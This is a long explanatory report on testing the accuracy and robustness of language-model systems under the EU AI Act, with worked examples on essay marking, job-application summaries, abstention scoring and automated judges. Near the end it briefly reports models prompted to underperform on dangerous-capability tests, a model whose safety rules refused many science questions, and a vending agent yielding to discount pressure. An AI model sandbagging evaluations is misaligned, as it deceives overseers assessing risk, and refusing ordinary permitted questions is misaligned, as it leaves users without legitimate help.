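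The list of disturbances comes from the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. For the essay program, it would include crooked scans, missing pages, crossed-out words, answers to the wrong question and an update to the rented model. Teachers and support staff will know of others. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a checklist for hiring software, adds limits on computing and data flow to the list. AESIA advises testing on hardware that matches what customers will have.

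The severity levels used in tests should be based on data from the field. The company could measure the sharpness of 1,000 scans from schools and test at the median and at the level that only 5% of scans fall below. It should also test scans beyond the limit stated in its instructions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75*, technical solutions may include mechanisms that safely interrupt a system outside "predetermined boundaries". Beyond the stated limit, the system should refuse to give a mark, and a confident mark should count as an error even if it is close to the correct one.

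Using the same essays in every condition makes the comparison much more precise. With 400 typed essays and 400 different scanned ones, the 95% interval for system B's two-point drop would be about plus or minus five points. If the same 400 essays are used in both forms, and 14 become unacceptable when scanned while six become acceptable, the interval is about plus or minus two points.

#### Testing the fallbacks

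The Act allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so a test of the model alone can understate or overstate what users get. Suppose that on the worst scans the model alone marks 70 of 100 essays acceptably. The finished program refuses 40 of them and marks 53 of the other 60 acceptably. If teachers then mark 38 of the refused essays acceptably, the total is 91. In exam week, when no teacher is free, those 40 pupils get no mark and the total is 53.

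Fallbacks can also introduce errors. AESIA describes a system that ranks employees for promotion and lacks information about some of them. It alerts staff to the gaps and offers a second ranking that estimates the missing data from colleagues with complete records. These estimates are also predictions, and they may be least accurate for employees with unusual careers, so the provider has to test the second ranking separately.

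*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists stress testing and fault injection in a realistic environment among the checks for Article 15. For the essay program, an engineer could cut the connection to the language model halfway through a batch and see whether any essay gets a mark based on only part of its text. The engineer should also check that the backup doesn't depend on the same supplier, because an outage at that supplier would disable both.

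A specification for the essay program might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Robustness of the essay program |
|---|---|
| What is measured | Whether the finished program, with its fallbacks, still marks acceptably when scans are poor or a component fails |
| What counts as an error | A mark more than five points from the examiners', or any mark on a page beyond the stated limits; refusals within the limits go in a separate count |
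| Over which cases | 600 essays, each in a clean version and eight disturbed ones, with severities taken from last year's scans |
| By which statistic | Share of acceptable marks in each condition, with a 95% confidence interval, and share of essays marked acceptably in all of them |
| With what pass mark | Lower end of the interval at least 80% in every condition within the limits; a drop of more than five points leads to an investigation |
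| For how long | A new test before each exam session and after any change to the model, instructions or scanning software |

### When the system learns from its own results

Article 15(4) has a separate rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, the Act's term for biased outputs influencing the input for future operations. AESIA applies its advice on feedback loops to systems that learn automatically and to systems that providers retrain for an update.

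Suppose the essay company retrains its program every year on the final marks that teachers approved. Each new version adds a bias of two points against pupils writing in a second language, because the training data contain few of their essays. Teachers see the program's mark first and correct only a quarter of the bias. The next version learns the remaining 1.5 points and adds two more, for a total of 3.5. The bias grows to about 4.6 points the year after and eventually approaches eight.

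The ordinary test, which compares the program with the teachers' final marks, would miss most of the bias because the teachers' marks have drifted as well. It would show a gap of half a point in the first year and never more than two points. The company needs a set of essays that are kept out of all training and that examiners mark without seeing the program's output. Before release, it can also simulate several rounds of retraining and measure the bias after each one. If the bias grows, the company can train the program only on marks that teachers gave independently.

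### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Engineers often make a model more robust by training it on disturbed inputs. This might lower the program's accuracy on typed essays from 92% to 90% but raise it on poor scans from 70% to 86%. The retrained version would then be more accurate overall if more than one essay in nine is a poor scan, so whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the program's intended purpose.

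Researchers disagree about whether making a system more robust must make it less accurate. Part of the answer is mathematical. If any two inputs with different right answers are more than 2ε apart, a system can give each input the answer of its nearest neighbour and be both correct and unaffected by changes of up to ε. Any loss of accuracy then comes from limited data or the training method. If inputs with different right answers lie closer together, no system can be both fully accurate and robust to changes of that size. For example, a program trained to ignore every one-word change will also ignore a missing "not", even when it changes the right answer.

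The practical evidence is mixed too. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a common training technique raised accuracy but made some models more vulnerable to attack, and other research in which large, varied datasets made systems more robust. Some model designs also balance accuracy and robustness better than others. A provider that blames low accuracy on robustness should therefore show which alternatives it tried.

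### Do robustness standards need to be specific?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. A tester has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

Two studies of neural networks that detect disease in images tested different kinds of robustness. One subjected a model that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides to six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The other trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both compared AUROC before and after the attacks or the change of data, but neither result would substitute for the other.

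The comparison shows that the same word can refer to very different tests, but it is weaker evidence that the two products need different tests. The training and test images in the kidney study also came from different sources, and a hospital might reasonably want to know how well either model performs with a new scanner and under attack.

Existing documents leave most of these choices to the provider. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which the European standards bodies have adopted as a technical report, surveys methods for neural networks. Statistical methods measure how far performance falls from its level on an undisturbed test set, formal methods prove properties mathematically, and empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgment. Part 2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. Tamponi and colleagues expect the planned Part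 3 to cover attacks and distribution shift but doubt it will be detailed enough. The series covers only neural networks.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the May 2026 draft of prEN 18282, is more developed on deliberate attacks. It covers tampering with training data or models, misleading inputs, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each. It has clauses on when to test, what to assume about an attacker's knowledge and what results to accept. A provider that can't reasonably use a technique may choose another and justify the choice. The draft acknowledges that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks. Accidental faults are outside its scope, and the separate European standard for them is still only a project.

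Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for principles and terms, and more specific standards for each field. The field standards would list typical disturbances, their causes and suitable tests. Providers could use a shared repository to suggest new methods between official updates. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Commission's request allows specifications for particular uses, while its research centre prefers a small number of general requirements.

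More documents would add work for committees that are already late, and companies might fill an open repository with tests that their own products pass. The lists of disturbances are the most promising part of the proposal. A list for exam marking could keep a provider from overlooking handwriting, and committees could agree on it without first agreeing on how many incorrect marks are tolerable.

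### Repeated runs and reworded instructions

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so its provider has to measure run-to-run variation before it can attribute a change to anything else. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the task succeeds. A program that always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20 has a consistency of 1. One that succeeds in four of five runs on every task also has an 80% success rate, but its consistency is 0.36. Teachers could learn which essays the first program can't handle, while the second might fail on any of them.

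Rabanser and colleagues (February 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and how well a model predicts its own failures, improved only slightly. Developers have released stronger models since the study was published. Coding agents did fairly well in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), where repeated runs were unanimous on success in 81% to 97% of cases, though the cost of a run typically varied by 12% to 23%.

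Results on rewording prompts conflict more. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of creatures that models invent for another planet. Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across six prompt wordings that differed only in details such as "imagine" or "picture". Each average came from ten responses, so part of the range may be due to chance. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which adding spaces or polite phrases changed how models classified text.

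By contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found that rewording questions caused no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices about whether to protect a living being or an object first. Another model reworded the questions, and 262 pairs remained after two AI judges checked that the meaning was the same. But this result concerns the overall share of choices, which would stay the same if 20 answers switched one way and 20 the other, even though 15% of the answers had changed. A higher mark for one pupil doesn't help another whose mark falls after a rewording, so the essay company should count changes for each essay.

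*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared how much responses vary when a prompt is repeated and when it is reworded, which is the comparison a provider needs. Across 42 models, average similarity was 0.821 for responses to an identical prompt and 0.781 for responses to reworded versions, so rewording added only a little to the existing variation. Similar text can still contain opposite conclusions, so the essay company would have to compare marks rather than wording.

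No known style of instruction solves the problem. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts that tell a model to score text, much as the essay program does. None of six prompt features, including length and the layout of the criteria, consistently brought different models' scores closer together. The company can keep its own wording constant, but schools may edit the scoring scheme. The company could test ten rewordings of the scheme, with five runs each, and limit how far an essay's mark may move.

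Rabanser and colleagues also treat a translated instruction as a form of rewording. A company that sells the program in several countries should report results for each language separately, as it does for groups of pupils. Translating English test essays into Estonian would not be enough to measure the program's accuracy in that language, because the translations would lack the mistakes that Estonian pupils make.

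## Measuring error in generated text

A text can be summarized correctly in more than one way, so errors in a summary are harder to count than errors in yes-or-no answers.

Suppose a hospital receives 500 applications for a payroll clerk job. A program built on a large language model turns each application into a summary of about 20 statements and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then decides whom to interview. Annex III of the AI Act lists the analysis and filtering of job applications as a high-risk use, so the program's provider must meet the accuracy duty in Article 15. The summaries are also personal data, so an applicant can have a single false statement corrected even if the rest are accurate.

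### Five kinds of error

One applicant has run payrolls for five years, holds the certificate the job requires, and once took a nine-month career break. The program could misrepresent her in at least five ways.

| Error | Example | How a tester finds it |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | "Two years of payroll experience" | Compare the claim with the application |
| Unsupported claim | "Works well under pressure", which nothing in the application suggests | Look for a passage that supports the claim |
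| Harmful omission | No mention of the certificate | List the important facts before reading the summary |
| Misleading emphasis | Four sentences on the career break and half a sentence on her experience | Compare recruiters' decisions with and without the summary |
| Wrong ranking | A place below applicants who lack the certificate | Compare the order with one that experienced recruiters agreed on |

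The unsupported claim may well be true, so whether it is a "hallucination" depends on the definition. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods, but mentions a common alternative, text with no basis in the training data or the prompt. The alternative suits summaries better, because a recruiter will assume that every statement comes from the application.

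The tester checks the summary only against the application. If the applicant invented her certificate, a summary that mentions it still counts as correct in this test, so the recruiter has to check the certificate separately.

Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by how many words it shares with a reference text. They do not capture factual consistency, according to *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*. "Two years of payroll experience" and "five years of payroll experience" differ by only one word, so the false version would score almost as well as the true one.

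### Scoring a summary claim by claim

The tester first splits each summary into claims that can be true or false on their own. "She ran payrolls for five years at two hospitals" contains at least three claims, about what she did, for how long and where. The splitting rule affects the result, because a summary with one false claim is 90% correct if it is split into ten claims and 95% correct if it is split into 20. The specification should include the rule, with examples, and the tester should apply it to every program.

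Next, someone compares each claim with the application and marks it as supported, contradicted or absent. Counting contradicted and absent claims separately helps the developer, because a contradicted claim often means that the program misread the document, while an absent one means that it added something.

The tester then weights each error by its likely consequence. A wrong month in an employment date might count as 1 penalty point, and a wrong statement about an essential requirement as 20. A program that gets 200 dates wrong would then receive 200 points, while one that gets 30 essential requirements wrong would receive 600, despite making far fewer errors. The weights are value judgments, like deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed melanoma, so the report should also give the unweighted counts.

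Finally, the tester reports accuracy both per claim and per summary, because the two figures can differ greatly. If 98% of claims are correct and errors are independent, the chance that a summary of 20 claims contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A provider could truthfully advertise "98% accurate" for a program that makes a mistake about roughly one in three applicants. For 95% of such summaries to be free of errors, about 99.7% of claims would have to be correct.

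Errors are often not independent. If the program misreads a CV with two columns, it may get ten claims wrong at once. The tester should therefore count the affected summaries directly instead of relying on this calculation. The tester should also use the summary as the unit when computing the confidence interval, for the same reason that several photographs of one patient do not count as independent cases.

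### Omissions, emphasis and ranking

Claim checking misses omissions because the tester only looks at what the program wrote, so even an empty summary would have no errors. To measure omissions, two recruiters read each application before they see the summary and list the facts relevant to the job's criteria. If the 500 applications contain 4,000 such facts and the summaries include 3,800, the program has kept 95% of them. This percentage is like sensitivity, with the listed facts as the cases to find.

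A summary has to leave most things out, so an omission should count as an error only if the fact is on the recruiters' lists. The tester should also record whom each omission hurts. Leaving out a certificate harms the applicant, while leaving out the expiry of a work permit may harm the employer. A program that mostly drops favourable facts about people with foreign qualifications could discriminate against them even if it kept 95% of facts overall.

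Misleading emphasis is harder to measure, since every sentence may be true and every important fact present. The best evidence comes from comparing the decisions of recruiters who read the full applications with those of recruiters who read only the summaries. Suppose the first group invites 60 of 200 applicants and the second invites 58, but only 47 names are on both lists. The totals differ by two, but 24 applicants got a different result. Two groups that both read the full applications would also disagree about some applicants, so the tester has to measure that disagreement and subtract it.

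To test the ranking, the tester can count how often the program puts pairs of applicants in the same order as a panel of recruiters, leaving out pairs that the panel considers equal. When the program's own scores are too close to justify an order, the interface should show a tie. For example, if one applicant scores 81 and another 80, and each score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, their order would reverse in about four runs out of ten.

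### When the program declines to answer

The recruiter can also ask the program questions, such as whether an applicant has a driving licence. Suppose program A answers all 100 questions in a test and gets 30 wrong. Program B answers 60 of them, gets 6 wrong and leaves the other 40 to the recruiter.

A has the higher plain accuracy, with 70 correct answers to B's 54. But if the specification allows at most 10% of the answers given to be wrong, B passes and A fails, because 30% of A's answers are wrong. If this error limit were the only requirement, a program could pass by answering one easy question and declining the rest, so the specification also needs a minimum share of questions answered.

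#### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that this choice of score affects how developers train models. When a benchmark measures only accuracy, "I don't know" gets no points and a guess has some chance of getting one, so guessing is always at least as good. A model that admits uncertainty will rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

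Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold t and to penalise wrong answers accordingly:

score = correct answers − wrong answers × t / (1 − t)

Declining to answer scores zero. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence is greater than t. Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties for wrong answers.

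| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain accuracy) | 0 | **70** | 54 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | **48** |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | **36** |
| 90% | 9 | −200 | **0** |

B is better at any threshold above 40%. At 90%, it does no better than a program that never answers. (Kalai and colleagues' paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

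#### Replies to the argument

Models may not be able to follow such a rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a version of it on four leading models. The models declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than they would have by always declining.

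Moon tested small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found that they barely responded to the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Larger models may do better, but the result shows that a high refusal rate does not necessarily indicate caution. A tester should vary the threshold and check whether the model declines the questions it would have got wrong.

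A developer can also apply the threshold outside the model, by estimating how likely each answer is to be correct and suppressing those below t. This guarantees that a higher threshold never produces more answers. But when Moon calibrated the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, the method did worse at a threshold of 75% than offering "I abstain" as an option. A threshold that a provider calibrated on applications from payroll clerks may therefore not work for applications from nurses.

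Others dispute how much of the problem scoring explains. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs, which would make managing and disclosing errors the realistic goal. It also notes that developers train models on ratings from people, who tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Both explanations are compatible with the point about guessing, since a better scoring rule could reduce errors without eliminating them. *I-CALM* (2026) states the rewards and penalties in the prompt when people use the model, rather than changing the benchmarks.

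Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the use. The provider of a recruitment program has an easier task because it knows the use. If the program declines a question, the recruiter spends a few minutes reading the original application, whereas a wrong answer about an essential requirement may mean that an applicant misses out on an interview. The provider can set the penalty to reflect this difference and explain its reasons in the technical documentation.

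Refusals can also do harm. If the program declines to answer 5% of questions about domestic applicants and 30% of questions about people with foreign diplomas, a busy recruiter may neglect the second group. The provider should report the refusal rate for each group and test how recruiters respond to refusals.

#### What current models do

Some public tests now penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) scores models on difficult factual questions by subtracting the percentage answered incorrectly from the percentage answered correctly, with no penalty for declining. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The October 2026 version removed questions that most models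 could already answer, so the test has not become easier.

The same benchmark has a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's rate works out to more than half, because wrong answers made up about 12 of the 21 points it did not get right. Someone who read "hallucination rate" as the share of all answers that are false would greatly overestimate that model's errors. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer almost every question it would otherwise get wrong, even if it answers very few correctly.

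A model may also decline for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5, an earlier model whose safety rules blocked many science questions. The testing company Vals AI sent the refused questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the combined score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 93.18%. Counting the refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56%, which is the right figure for a product that doesn't include the second model.

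### Automated judges

If checking a claim takes one minute, a person would need about 167 hours to check the 10,000 claims in the hospital's summaries. Many developers therefore use an automated judge, a language model that grades the output of another. Judges also make mistakes, so the share of outputs that a judge flags usually differs from the share that contain an error.

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 summaries and flags 12% as containing an important error. Some of these flags are false alarms, and the judge has missed some errors. Here a faulty summary is the positive case, s is the judge's sensitivity and c is its specificity:

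flagged share = true rate × s + (1 − true rate) × (1 − c)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged share + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

| Judge | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to flag | 12% | 80% | 95% | 0.07 / 0.75 = 9.3% |
| Slow to flag | 12% | 60% | 99% | 0.11 / 0.59 = 18.6% |

The same 12% can therefore mean that fewer than one in ten summaries are faulty, or almost one in five. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The paper treats "correct" as the positive result, so anyone who uses its version to measure errors has to swap sensitivity and specificity.

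#### How many human labels the correction needs

The developer can only estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, by having people label some of the same summaries. That adds uncertainty, which the confidence interval must include. Without adjustments for small samples, the standard error is:

√[ f(1 − f)/n + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ ] / (s + c − 1)

Here f is the share of summaries the judge flagged, n the number it read, r the corrected error rate, m₁ the number of labelled summaries with an error and m₀ the number without one. The table uses Lee and colleagues' adjusted version for the judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

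| Labelled summaries with an error | Labelled summaries without one | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2% to 14% |
| 400 | 100 | 2% to 14% |
| 100 | 400 | 6% to 12% |

Labelling more faulty summaries hardly helps, because about 91% of the summaries are correct and a small error in the estimated false alarm rate affects all of those. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how many summaries of each kind to label. In one of their examples, with a weaker judge, it takes about 200 labels to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

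Before adopting a judge, the developer should check whether it needs one. Without a judge, if people labelled 500 randomly chosen summaries and found the same error rate, the interval would run from about 7% to 12%. That is slightly narrower than the best interval in the table, which also takes 500 labels. Finding 100 faulty summaries by random sampling would require labelling more than 1,000 summaries. The developer could plant errors instead, but these may be easier to spot than real ones.

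Lee and colleagues reached a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though the strongest came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a judge did help. Judges are most useful when they are very accurate and when the error rate being measured is near 50%, where a small human sample is least precise. A recruitment program's error rate should be much lower.

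#### When the correction goes wrong

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the formula becomes unstable as s + c − 1 approaches zero, the value for a judge that flags at random. It also fails when a developer measures the judge's error rates on one model and reuses them for another. On biology questions, s + c − 1 for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Reusing error rates across models in these tests gave a confident but wrong result, ranking the better model as worse.

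The recruitment provider could make the same mistake after an update. Suppose the new version still has an error rate of 9.3%, but its errors are subtler and the judge now detects only 60% of them. The judge would flag about 10.1% of summaries, and the old correction would convert this to an estimated error rate of 6.8%, so the provider would report an improvement that hadn't happened. To avoid this, it should label new summaries after every important change to the model.

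To rely less on the judge, evaluators can have people check a random sample, then add the average difference between the people's results and the judge's to the share the judge flagged overall. If the judge flags 12% of all summaries, and in a random sample of 500 it flags 13% while people find errors in 10%, the estimate is 12 − 3 = 9%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a more elaborate version with 500 to 1,500 human labels. Poor judges made the method less efficient, but its estimates stayed valid when the judges were biased, when they made similar mistakes and when all of them failed on the same 8% of cases.

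This safety depends on the labelled sample being drawn at random from the outputs under test. Lee and colleagues point out that the estimate can be wrong if the provider uses an old sample with a different error rate. Their own formula allows for that difference as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A provider that can label a new random sample for each version should generally prefer the random audit.

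Using a judge may also fail to improve the estimate. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared judges' scores with workers' ratings and found that adding the judges' predictions to a small set of human labels did not consistently make the estimates more stable. Adding them also widened the intervals at every labelling budget.

Human annotators also make mistakes. If they miss the same subtle errors as the judge, the judge will appear to have caught everything. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the estimated sensitivity then measures agreement with the annotators rather than with the truth. The developer can correct for this if the annotators' error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. Independence is doubtful when, for example, a badly scanned CV confuses both. The provider should have experienced recruiters recheck some of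 the labels against the original applications.

### What the provider of a recruitment program has to document

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, a November 2026 study, turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the AI Act into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. University researchers wrote it with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They assume a program that extracts information from CVs, scores and ranks applicants using another company's language model, and leaves the final decision to a recruiter.

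The checklist requires the provider to state and justify a threshold for accuracy but doesn't suggest one. This is consistent with the Act, but two providers could answer every question equally well and have very different error rates. The questions are more useful for finding gaps in a test plan. Several concern what recruiters learn when applicants' scores are too close to separate, whether the program can decline to give a result when it is very uncertain, and what happens to a CV from someone in a group on which nobody has tested the program.

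One suggested kind of evidence is an ablation test, in which the developer removes one item from a CV and runs the program again. If deleting a hobby lowers an applicant's rank by 40 places, the score depends on something that has little to do with payroll work. The test does not require access to the model's internal workings. The study finds that companies building on someone else's model often lack that access. The developer of a general-purpose model gives authorities more detailed documentation than it has to give its business customers, even though those customers are responsible for the finished product.

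The researchers have not yet tested the checklist in user studies at companies that run such programs, so there is no evidence that using it makes products more accurate.

A specification for the hospital's program might look like this, with invented pass marks:

| Entry | Summaries of job applications |
|---|---|
| What is measured | Whether each summary gives a recruiter a true and sufficient account of the application |
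| What counts as an error | A false or unsupported claim, or the omission of a fact on the recruiters' list; refusals go in a separate count |
| Over which cases | 1,000 applications drawn at random from several employers, with extra cases for CVs in unusual formats and foreign qualifications |
| By which statistic | Errors per claim, share of summaries with an error about an essential requirement, share of listed facts included, and refusals, all by group |
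| With what pass mark | Upper end of the 95% interval at most 2% for summaries with an error about an essential requirement; at least 95% of listed facts included in every group |
| For how long | A new human-labelled sample after each change to the model or instructions, and every six months otherwise |

The entries for emphasis and ranking need separate specifications because their evidence comes from recruiters' decisions and pairs of applicants, not from single summaries.

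### When no single result is right

The hospital may later buy an AI agent that works with little supervision. It could read the applications, email people about missing documents, arrange interviews and propose a shortlist of ten. Experienced recruiters might draw up different shortlists that are all reasonable.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that accuracy fits AI agents poorly because it presupposes a standard of correctness. Its example is an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Consistency raises the same problem, since testers usually measure it as the variation in accuracy or robustness over time. The paper considers robustness a better fit because it concerns stable behaviour when conditions change, but argues that the Act treats it too narrowly, mainly as resistance to technical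 faults.

In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. Most of its separate actions were sensible, so an average over them could have looked good even though the agent lost money.

Their objection is stronger against particular metrics than against the legal duty. The Commission defines accuracy as performing the task a system was designed for, which allows several acceptable results. Gardhouse and colleagues rely on a narrower definition from a 2019 expert group, which refers to correct judgments. But the broader definition only helps if someone specifies what performing the task means, and providers can do this in at least three ways.

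**Task completion.** The provider lists conditions that any acceptable result must meet. For the shortlist, the conditions might be that all ten people hold the certificate, the agent has read every application and every applicant has received a reply. Some benchmarks for agents already work this way. According to Artificial Analysis, EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA grades the final state of the databases an agent has worked on, regardless of the steps it took. However, a shortlist of ten qualified but mediocre applicants would still pass. A panel of recruiters could also judge whether each shortlist is acceptable, which covers quality without requiring a single correct list.

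**Bounded harm.** The provider defines results that must not occur, such as rejecting someone without a recruiter's approval or sending one applicant's documents to another, and measures how often they occur. By the rule of three, 300 trial runs without such a result are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. It is safer to give the agent no means of sending rejections. The specification should therefore state the agent's permissions, since a hospital that grants more of them is using an untested system. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act for placing few duties on deployers, who control these permissions.

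In a process check, the tester examines how the agent reached its result. The tester can use logs to see whether the agent opened every application and applied the same criteria to each, and can rerun the task with only the name changed to see whether the name affects the result. The tester should rely on recorded actions more than on the agent's own explanation, because research that Gardhouse and colleagues cite suggests that such explanations may not reflect the reasoning behind a model's behaviour. Process checks can't replace the other two kinds of check, because a sound process can still produce a poor shortlist.

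Automated judges are riskier for evaluating agents than for evaluating summaries, because their error rate can depend on the path the agent took. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) finds that adding judges does not make up for missing human labels unless strong assumptions hold. It recommends random human audits with known selection probabilities, though its main results come from partly simulated data.

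The risk management duty in Article 9 fills part of the gap, since it doesn't depend on a correct answer. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the duty covers harms from unforeseen interactions.

Some disagreements about results are about priorities. In the housing example, a city council could decide that families with children come before single adults, and the provider could then test how often the agent follows that rule. If the council has not decided, two testers with different views on housing policy could disagree about whether the same allocation is right, and a larger sample would not settle who was correct.

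## Deciding whether a public benchmark counts as evidence

A company that builds a product on someone else's language model has some evidence before it runs its own tests, because the model's developer usually publishes benchmark scores. Suppose the company sells a program that helps council staff decide applications for housing benefit. The program looks up the rules in a database, reads the applicant's documents and answers questions, such as whether rent from a lodger counts as income. Annex III covers systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, so Article 15 would normally apply. In its technical documentation, the company writes that the underlying model scores 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. An auditor has to decide how much evidence that score provides about the program's own performance.

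### Ranking models and approving a system

Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) distinguish learner-centred from application-centred evaluation. In a learner-centred evaluation, researchers keep the test fixed and compare models or training methods ("learners"). In an application-centred evaluation, the tester starts with a fixed use and chooses the data, errors and pass mark to suit it. The AI Act's accuracy duty calls for application-centred evaluation, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who draw on Hutchinson's work, worry that companies will offer learner-centred evaluations as proof of compliance.

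A benchmark flaw that is harmless when ranking models can be serious when testing whether a system meets a legal pass mark. If a benchmark scores every model ten points too high, the ranking stays the same, but a system that should fail may pass.

The AI Act does ask a learner-centred question in one place. A general-purpose model can count as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes to measure this by combining four benchmarks of general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics and programming:

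| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Graduate-level science | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 |

The formula multiplies each result, written as a fraction, by its weight, adds the products and subtracts 5.25. The threshold is the score of a reference model (0.99 if that model is GPT-4o). The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of results on which models differ most. In the research behind this method, three such combinations explained 97% of the variance in models' capabilities. Model rankings on benchmarks with very different names therefore tend to reflect the same few general abilities.

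The formula is convenient for comparing models but not for approving the housing program. It lets a model offset ten lost points in science with about 14 extra points in mathematics, but skill at algebra wouldn't make up for misreading tenancy agreements in a benefits program.

The two purposes also give companies opposite incentives. A provider citing a benchmark under Article 15 wants a high score, while a developer hoping to avoid the systemic-risk rules may want a low one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their scores on tests of harmless ones.

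### What the 90% leaves open

Developers normally test the model alone, but Article 15 applies to the whole system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies this as a general difficulty in applying machine learning research to Article 15. Suppose the housing program's model answers 95% of questions correctly when it has the right rules. If the database supplies outdated rules for 10% of questions and the model gets all of those wrong, the program's accuracy falls to about 86%. Updating the database would not change the model's MMLU score.

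MMLU also tests a different task from the one the program performs. It consists of exam questions, while council staff need the program to apply rules to a particular person's documents. Eriksson and colleagues cite a similar objection to bar exams as tests of legal skill, since lawyers don't answer exam questions in their daily work. They also describe a comparison of medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians wanted AI for. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and the tasks clinicians requested most urgently had no benchmark.

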